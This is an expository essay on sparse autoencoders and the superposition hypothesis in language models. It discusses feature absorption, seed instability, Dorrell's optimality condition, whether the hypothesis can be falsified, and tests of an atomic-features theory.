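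Larger dictionaries add some information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Others could only replace latents that already behaved similarly. A second SAE, trained on the first one's decoder directions, broke many latents down into combinations of broader ones. For example, "Einstein" became "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

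*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem that is harder to notice, in latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter. One latent for Gemma 2 2B responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" responded instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing it without its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

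The model therefore still used the information that "short" begins with S, although the latent labeled "begins with S" did not activate. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

### The penalty before and after

Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "dog" and "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so the activation for a labrador is the sum of the two directions. Of 100 tokens about dogs, 20 are about labradors. Two dictionaries with two latents each can reconstruct all 100 activations perfectly:

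| Dictionary | Penalty for a labrador | Penalty for another dog | Total for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "labrador", both active on labradors | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 120 |
| "Dog other than a labrador" and "labrador", never active together | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 | 108 |

In the second dictionary, the "labrador" latent points halfway between the two original directions and has absorbed the "dog" feature. An ordinary encoder can produce this arrangement. If the first latent's encoder direction is the "dog" direction minus the "labrador" direction, its activation is 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors. Absorption needs no extra latents, so keeping the dictionary small does not prevent it.

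If every dog were a labrador or a poodle, and each breed had its own direction, the "dog" latent would become unnecessary. A dictionary with "dog", "labrador" and "poodle" would have a penalty of 200 for the 100 tokens, while one with only the two breeds would have a penalty of 141. This happened to base64. TopK SAEs do not penalise activation strength, but their fixed number of active latents creates a similar incentive, since one latent can replace two.

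### Dorrell's condition

William Dorrell generalises this result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. He studies the usual objective without an encoder, so each activation gets whichever non-negative strengths minimise the loss. Any remaining distortion must come from the objective and the data.

Dorrell asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change can reduce its loss. For any two latents i and j, one requirement is

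1 − cos θ ≤ (largest strength of j while i is off) / (average strength of j)

where θ is the angle between their decoder directions. Let i be "dog" and j be "labrador" in the first dictionary. "Labrador" is never active while "dog" is off, so the right-hand side is zero. The condition can then hold only if cos θ is 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that switches on only while another is active.

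The second dictionary passes easily. The left-hand side is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. If labradors occur on one token in 1,000, the maximum strength of their latent is 1,000 times its average.

Feature splitting is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks hierarchies, because the objective removes strict hierarchies from the dictionary whether or not the network has them. Once a parent latent has split, the objective also does not favor restoring it in an even larger dictionary.

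### Opposed pairs and single rays

The same objective explains the pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found pointing in opposite directions. For example, a variable might be 0 on 30% of tokens, 1 on 30% and 2 on 40%. The SAE can learn an offset and use latents only for departures from it. With an offset of 0, the average departure is 1.1. With an offset of 1, the median, it falls to 0.7, but values now lie on both sides of the offset, so the variable needs two opposite latents.

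Dorrell proves that a variable on a single line never needs more than two latents. If the penalty is small and the variable is at its lowest value on more than half of tokens, it needs only one. The same reasoning implies that an on/off feature present on 60% of tokens would get a latent that fires when the feature is absent.

With more dimensions and enough latents, splitting continues much further. One latent pointing straight at an activation has a lower penalty than two in different directions, so the best very wide dictionary has at most one active latent per token. Each latent covers the activations along one ray from the offset, and activations very close to the offset need no latent. If the data is varied, the dictionary could approach one latent for every token in the sample.

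Real dictionaries have hundreds of active latents per token and are far from this limit. But the limit shows that adding latents still improves the objective after each feature has one.

### A diagnostic on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2, using the kind of web text used in training. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 of its more active latents violated the condition. Smaller tests on sets of up to 100 latents found no violations either.

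When he used the same SAE on other material, he found 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. The violations came from French and German Wikipedia and from computer code, and English Wikipedia produced none. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". In French text it was active so often that some latents for grammatical words switched on only while it was active. In English text, it was almost never active when those latents were.

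The test can therefore signal, with little compute, that an SAE no longer suits the data, but it misses many problems. A pair can pass because of a single token on which the child is active and the parent is off. At layer 10, only three pairs failed, even though the SAE's reconstruction was worse than using the average activation. Dorrell also notes that the condition is necessary for an optimal dictionary but not sufficient.

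### Shapes that an encoder can miss

An SAE's encoder adds restrictions beyond those of the dictionary objective. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the type of encoder determines the regions of activation space in which a latent can be active. A concept gets its own latent only if it occupies a region whose shape the encoder allows.

In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of a JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent a learned threshold. Both designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of latents, those with the largest values, can be active at once, so their regions are wedges that spread out from a point. This design assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each concept needs about the same number of latents.

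The researchers tested these assumptions on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. They scored each latent by how completely and exclusively it detected a cluster, with 1 as a perfect score. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that no line could separate. In another test, five clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it used more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

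Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which activates latents according to an activation's distance from learned points. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test, and in a vision model its latents were the most specific to single classes. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish methods that treat concepts as points from those that treat them as directions. Ordinary SAEs treat concepts as directions, which makes them cover a curve with several latents.

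These experiments used concepts that exclude one another, which suits a method based on distance. SpaDE's success on clusters therefore does not show that it would be better at recovering features in superposition, many of which are active at once. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025) does not claim that SpaDE is the best design for every purpose. But its tests show that two SAEs can fail on different concepts, and the paper points out that the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity do not reveal this.

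### Different seeds, different latents

If a dictionary found a model's unique set of features, training it again should give nearly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the seed, which sets an SAE's random starting weights. They paired the latents from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions.

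Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries from separate training runs on the same model. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of one dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a single run can miss interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

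Agreement depends on the method. Ordinary ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones, though *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that TopK SAEs can reach a consistency score of 0.80 out of 1 with suitable design choices. The amount of training data also matters, and an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well long before its latents settle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents closely matched the reference SAE's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

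Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Comparing only decoder directions, they found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

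Together, the unstable latents still occupied a similar subspace from one run to the next. A toy experiment suggests why. It used activations built from 100 features, 20 of them confined to one plane. Different SAEs consistently recovered the other 80 but divided up the plane differently. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, so sharing it is a much looser form of agreement than sharing individual latents.

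This method also provides a control that automated interpretability scores lack. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still had convincing explanations.

### Sensible groups that a model may not use

Even if runs agreed perfectly, a deeper doubt would remain. In a thought experiment in his essay for Apollo Research, Jake Mendel imagines a space in which every sentence on the internet is a point, and the distance between two points is their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. A clustering method would find sensible groups for "boats" and "blue".

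In a space organised by distance in meaning, similar sentences would form real groups because people write many of them and the space places them close together. A model could use this space without representing any group separately. To the extent that training an SAE is like clustering, it would produce interpretable latents in such a space whether or not the model was built from features.

The comparison is more exact in Dorrell's wide limit, where a dictionary has one active latent per token and so sorts activations into groups by direction. It is looser for current SAEs, which use many latents at once. Steering might not settle the matter either, because moving a point towards the "boats" group would probably make a model write about boats even if the model used only distances.

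Mendel does not claim that real activations form a space of this kind. He also accepts that better SAEs would make his alternative less likely. The more accurately a few latents reconstruct each activation and predict its effects, the fewer other theories can explain that success.

### What the reconstruction error may hide

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained, so other theories could still explain much that current dictionaries do not. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides this kind of error into features the SAE has not yet learned, a dense component, and error that the SAE itself introduces. The paper suggests that the unlearned features and the dense component make up most of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and that the error introduced by the SAE makes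 up most of the rest.

Some of the error the objective introduces is easy to calculate. Increasing a latent's strength improves the reconstruction but raises the penalty, so training stops before the reconstruction is exact. In the objective Dorrell uses, the penalty is 2λ times the total strength, so the remaining error along an active latent's direction should equal λ. For the GPT-2 SAE, λ was typically 2.32 and the measured error was 2.38.

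The error can also contain whole features. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each of the latents is off, and a stronger penalty allows it to leave out more. However, if a child feature such as "labrador" has no latent, some of its direction must leak into the latent for its parent, "dog". A latent's direction can therefore be slightly wrong because of features missing from the dictionary.

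The size of the error does not show whether it comes mainly from such missing features or from curves and relations that a sparse sum describes badly.

### Correcting the known distortions

Defenders can reply that a distortion with a known cause is a reason to improve the SAE. Researchers can add the missing strength back to a latent, and the opposed pairs of dense latents disappear when an SAE allows negative strengths. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing either of two matched latents has the same effect on the model's output, which would catch pairs that look alike but work differently.

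This reply is convincing for errors that researchers can measure independently, but weaker for absorption. Chanin and colleagues detected the gap at "short" because they already knew which words begin with S and could train a probe for that property. Researchers have no such list for a concept nobody has thought of, and no reliable one for deception. A new design can also replace one assumption with another, as SpaDE replaces flat boundaries with distances.

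Stability also doesn't show that a distortion has gone, because an objective that distorts the features in the same way each time will produce stable latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with the ordinary strength penalty were the most stable, with 81% of latents reappearing in nearly every run, but Dorrell's analysis shows that the same penalty splits hierarchies.

Claims about the model based on a latent are best supported when they concern the latent's direction and are backed by an intervention. If removing a latent specifically harms predictions about base64, the model uses information along that direction for base64. The feature may still be present in a text where the latent is inactive, because another latent may have absorbed it. Similarly, two separate latents may be parts of one feature.

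This also limits how strongly the stable latents support superposition. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8,500 latents reappeared in nearly every run, even though the layer has only 768 dimensions, and most of that stability vanished in a random network. This is better evidence than a raw count of interpretable latents. But SAEs trained on the nine coloured shapes from the earlier example could also find the same nine latents every time, although that network had only six features.

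## Can the hypothesis be refuted?

Several findings that seemed to contradict superposition turned out to be compatible with it once researchers widened the definition of a feature or attributed them to flaws in the dictionary. The hypothesis may have survived because it is right, or because no observation could contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of the field. SAEs assume that features are sparse and linear, so finding sparse, linear latents with them is a poor test of that assumption.

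Whether a claim can be refuted depends largely on its form. A single black swan proves the claim that some swans are black, and no number of white swans can refute it. That same swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Discussions of superposition contain claims of both kinds.

### From the weakest claim to the strongest

| Claim | What would count against it |
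|---|---|
| Some networks use superposition. | Nothing, since toy models already do. |
| A particular layer encodes a particular feature along a direction. | No linear readout recovers the feature to a stated accuracy on a stated set of texts. |
| A particular layer represents more features than it has dimensions. | A shorter list of variables explains what later layers do with the activations at least as simply. |
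| Feature directions overlap only because the layer lacks room, and the overlap causes errors. | Directions overlap when there is room to spare, or the overlap improves predictions. |
| Every feature in the layer is a single direction. | Later layers use a variable that the layer encodes as a curve, or by the length of a vector. |
| One list of sparse features describes every activation, and large enough dictionaries find it. | Dictionaries of different sizes, or from different texts, disagree even about common features. |

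Templeton and colleagues make only the weakest claim when they cite the toy models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The interesting question for these models is whether a layer has more features than dimensions.

To refute that claim, a critic needs variables that make the later computation easier to describe than a long list of sparse features would. Shai and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they predicted a ten-dimensional code from the structure of their training data. Finding 5,000 variables that merely reproduce a 5,000-dimensional activation would not be enough, because the activation's own coordinates already do that.

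The claims about overlap and single directions have already failed in some networks. Related words overlap helpfully in compressed word lists, and language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also lists a recurrent network that uses concentric layers to encode a token's position as distance from the centre. This violates even Olah's revised rule, under which a longer vector may only mean a more intense feature.

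### Making a claim about one feature testable

According to a survey by Lee and colleagues, the number of new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025. Many cite the hypothesis only to justify a method such as a probe or an SAE. They usually rely on the weak version, which says that some features are directions. As the survey points out, a defender of this version can answer any counterexample by saying that it wasn't one of the "some" features.

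Their remedy is to state four things in advance: the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of texts. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

average over the texts of loss(Wh + b, y) ≤ ε

where h is the activation, y is the feature's true value and ε is a tolerance chosen beforehand. They treat it as a separate claim that the model uses the feature, which requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

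One of their examples shows how much depends on the choice of feature. Researchers trained linear probes on a transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. If each variable is 1 or −1, the two codes are related by

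black = mine × black to move

A linear probe cannot multiply two variables, so it can succeed at "mine" and fail at "black". Changing the feature after the first result saved the linear account, but using the new feature also required a demanding prediction that could have failed. This kind of change adds to the hypothesis's claims about the network.

Researchers can also test claims about when a linear code should appear. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Such maps tended to exist for pairs that often occurred together in the training data. More exceptions to that pattern would count against the claim that frequent co-occurrence predicts a linear code.

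The survey's definition applies to one feature at a time, but superposition is a claim about how many features there are. To test it in the same way, researchers would have to list more features than the layer has dimensions and check that the model encodes and uses each one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* provides a suitable threshold for recovery. The list would also have to exclude features like "cat plus car", which only combine others. Even then, a failure would refute only that list. Shi and colleagues point out that in a trained network, researchers need a hypothesis about how properties of the input relate to activations before they can apply a definition of superposition, so if the test fails, either hypothesis could be wrong.

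### Where failures can go

When a model can answer questions about a concept but its dictionary has no latent for it, the usual explanation is that the dictionary is too small. This explanation can be reasonable, because Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule gives roughly the dictionary size needed to capture a concept of a given frequency. If concepts a hundred times as common as the rule requires regularly had no latent, dictionary size would be a poor explanation. Without such a rule, any missing latent could be attributed to dictionary size.

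Unexplained error is easier to reconcile with the hypothesis, because its size does not show what it consists of. A defender who says that it contains additional sparse features should be able to predict how fast it will shrink as dictionaries grow.

The superposition hypothesis can fit almost anything if it allows multidimensional features without restricting them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) restates superposition by writing an activation as a sum with one term per concept, where each term can trace out any shape. Features with a single direction are a special case. But if one "concept" may cover everything about the input, a single term can equal any activation, and the equation excludes nothing. Engels and colleagues' test for irreducible features helps by rejecting features that combine independent variables.

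The hypothesis is hardest to refute when features may be ones that nobody understands. In the discussion under Smith's essay on the strong feature hypothesis, a reader suggested that researchers cannot tell with current techniques whether the strong linear hypothesis is false, or whether it is true but the features mean nothing to people. Another reader asked what experiment could separate these possibilities even in principle. One answer was that researchers first need a definition of "feature" that does not rely on human interpretation.

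Smith thought researchers could tell the two apart, but they would have to find a structure that clearly does a job in the network's algorithm and does not fit the feature model. He offered the circles as evidence against one-dimensional features, though he conceded that someone could probably restate them in the old terms by adding "epicycles".

The reader then asked whether a transformer's layers of neurons were already a counterexample, since they are nonlinear. Smith replied that, based on the toy models, even these layers might be explained as approximate operations on directions, with whatever does not fit acting as noise. The reader answered that the hypothesis is a weak claim if the operations between directions can be very nonlinear.

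Smith seems right that a false linear account differs in principle from a true one with uninterpretable features, because a test need not involve labels. Suppose researchers replace each activation with a sum of at most 100 directions from a fixed dictionary and check whether the model's predictions stay nearly the same. If they do, but nobody can say what the directions mean, the linear account is true and the features are uninterpretable. If no dictionary works, the account is false at that level of sparsity. The dictionary's size also needs a limit, because a dictionary with a direction for every activation would always pass. In practice, a failed search might only mean that the sparse autoencoder used to learn the dictionary trained badly.

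### What the capacity of a layer does and does not predict

In February 2026, Garg and colleagues proved that the superposition hypothesis on its own does not rule out very similar feature directions, so finding such directions would not refute it.

They separate linear representation, in which the activation is a weighted sum of directions, from linear accessibility, in which a dot product with a fixed reading vector recovers each feature. Suppose there are n features, at most k of them are active at once, and the network must recover every possible combination to within a fixed error. Ignoring constant factors, the necessary width is:

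| How the network reads features | Enough dimensions | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| By any method, including nonlinear ones | k log(n/k) | – |
| By one dot product per feature | k² log n | (k²/log k) × log(n/k) |

The proof of the minimum starts from an n × n table of the dot products of every reading vector with every writing vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the others measure interference. Each vector has only m numbers, so the table's rank (its number of independent rows) is at most m. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every large group of features therefore contains a pair with noticeable interference. Counting these pairs shows that at least 2k features interfere with the reading of some feature, and at least k of them shift it in the same direction. When those k are active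 together, the error exceeds the limit. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the readout does not change how the minimum grows.

These bounds would test the hypothesis better if models had to handle every combination of features. If rare failures are acceptable, a width proportional to k log n is enough by Vompa's formula, and with 300 active features, k² is 300 times as large as k. A layer too narrow for the worst case may therefore make errors only on rare combinations. It may also read its features nonlinearly, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do the step-by-step decoding this requires. A model could then pack features too densely for an ordinary SAE's encoder to read, which gives defenders of the hypothesis another explanation for missing latents.

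The result about geometry comes from a simple construction. Take unit vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, one per feature, and two more, p and q, all nearly perpendicular to one another. For feature i, let

writing vector: aᵢ = cᵢ + λp

reading vector: bᵢ = cᵢ + λq

Since p and q are nearly perpendicular to everything else, bᵢ · aⱼ is close to cᵢ · cⱼ, which is 1 for the same feature and almost 0 for different ones, so the network can read every feature accurately. But with λ = 3, the writing vectors of any two features have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's own writing and reading vectors have a similarity of only about 0.1. As λ grows, the writing vectors of different features become almost parallel, and each feature's writing and reading vectors become almost perpendicular. This requires a wider layer in the proof, where the sufficient width grows with (1 + λ)⁴, a factor of 256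 in this example.

Superposition combined with a limit on the lengths of the vectors predicts the familiar nearly perpendicular directions. If no vector is longer than 1 and the error is at most 0.01, two writing vectors can have a similarity of at most about 0.15. If the error can be as large as 0.1, this upper limit rises to 0.55. Weight decay favors short vectors during training, so nearly perpendicular directions may still be common in practice.

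Finding many similar decoder directions in an SAE does not refute superposition. Strong overlap between the reading vectors of features and the writing vectors of unrelated features would be stronger evidence against it, although related features can tolerate such overlap if they usually occur together.

### The atomic theory

The same three researchers, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, set out to derive predictions that could fail in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). Their postulate is a strong form of the linear hypothesis. A fixed set of n "atomic" features exists, more than the layer has dimensions, and every activation is exactly a sum of at most k of their directions, with no negative strengths. A further condition ensures that two different lists of k active atoms never produce the same activation:

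‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

The columns of A are the atomic directions, v is any list of strengths with at most 2k nonzero entries, and γ is a fixed positive number.

From this they prove that the atomic dictionary is the only one with n latents, apart from reordering its entries, that describes every activation exactly and never uses more than k latents on an input. They also prove that any dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least k latents on some inputs, and that one with fewer than n latents must use at least 2k on some inputs.

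The theorem requires that, for every possible set of k atoms, there are inputs on which only those atoms are active, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes from earlier do not meet this condition, because no input is both red and blue without a shape, and the strengths never vary. As a result, nine conjunctions can describe the data with one active latent per input, while the six factors need two. Many combinations also never occur in language. With 10,000 atoms and ten active at once, the data would have to cover more than 10³³ sets.

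Real dictionaries are probably smaller than n, so the theory's most useful result is what the researchers call the recovery principle. Suppose a dictionary has N latents, uses the right number at a time and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It is then guaranteed to recover atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (the combined frequency of all atoms rarer than the N most common)

where pᵢ is the atom's frequency and C is a constant. Growing dictionaries should therefore recover a growing list of atoms, starting with the most common. This leads to three predictions:

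1. Many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents for features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries should have latents for both broad features and the narrower ones they contain, so a broad latent that disappears through splitting should eventually return.

### The tests

The researchers used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produced vectors with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b produced vectors with 4,096. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

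In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger dictionary. The shares were lower at other sizes, at 59% and 51% for 512 latents and 49% and 39% for 32,768. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts, though this pattern was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in 1%. The largest collection contained the other four, so some pairs of dictionaries were trained on overlapping text.

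They tested the third prediction on the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the best single latent for a category was most accurate, on average, in one of the two largest dictionaries. For words beginning with "a", a broad latent disappeared and then returned as dictionary size increased. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, one latent detected between 88% and 100% of words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" detected all the "ah" words but only 24–39% of the others. With 131,072, it detected at least 93% of each group.

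The researchers explain the dip by supposing that a dictionary has only a few latents for the features "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, it learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent is active for both animals. With three, it can learn the original features. They call the mixtures molecules. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, a Gemini latent responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

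But the number of latents active at a time also changed, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128, the dip disappeared, so too tight a limit on active latents probably caused it. This also makes the result easier to reconcile with Dorrell's proof about hierarchies, since a TopK SAE with a generous limit gains little by merging parent and child.

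The test on cities does not show that a single activation contains both a city's continent and its country. No dictionary reliably detected the continent until the researchers added the question "what continent is [city] in" to the input, and they asked about the country in a separate input.

### Whether a rival would predict the same

Latents can easily pass the direction test for persistence even if the manifold account is correct. Suppose a small dictionary covers a circle with eight evenly spaced latents and a larger one covers it with 24. Each of the eight lies within 7.5 degrees of a different latent in the larger dictionary, so the cosine similarity of each pair is at least 0.99. All eight pass the test, although the network has one circular feature and no atoms on the circle.

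Matching latents by when they are active is a stricter test. If a latent in the larger dictionary covers only a third of the arc covered by one in the smaller dictionary, their on/off activity has a correlation of about 0.58, below the 0.7 threshold for a match. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents still persisted under this test. A model made entirely of finely divided curves would not easily produce that result. The result also counts against the idea that larger dictionaries only split what smaller ones found.

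Common conjunctions could still persist in this way, and so could regularities in the text that the model had not learned to use. Principal components are a weak baseline for ruling out either possibility, because they must be perpendicular and they shift with the data. An untrained model given the same texts would be a stronger baseline, since latents for common words might persist there as well.

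The results are also weaker than those from a simulation in which the researchers planted the atoms themselves. With 4,096 atoms, eight active at a time, 94–96% of latents persisted by activity under a stricter threshold of 0.8. The gap may mean that the SAEs for the real models used the wrong number of latents, that many atoms were too rare, or that part of the activation does not consist of atoms.

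### What a failed test would have refuted

Low persistence would not have contradicted the recovery principle, which guarantees much less than was observed. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers about √N atoms, ignoring the constant. For 4,096 latents that is 64, or under 2% of the dictionary. The theory also requires the right number of active latents, which is unknown. If broad latents had failed to return in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a defender could have said the dictionary was still too small.

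The predictions were somewhat risky, because many researchers expected latents to be unstable and to keep splitting. If even the most common latents had changed from one dictionary to the next, the atomic theory would have lost most of its appeal. The weaker claim that a layer has more features than dimensions would have survived, because it doesn't require a unique list of features or a dictionary that can find it.

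The uniqueness theorem suggests a riskier test. If the atomic theory is right, the number of latents a dictionary needs for the hardest activations should fall from at least 2k to k when the dictionary's size reaches n, and then stop falling. If the model uses curves, the number should keep falling gradually as latents cover them more finely. Researchers would have to allow a small error and measure on new texts, because a large enough dictionary can memorise any finite sample. Smith suggested in 2024 that strong versions of the hypothesis imply a similarly abrupt change as SAEs grow, and he knew of no evidence for one even in toy models. Failing to find this drop would refute the atomic theory only if its defenders had first said how large they expect n to be.
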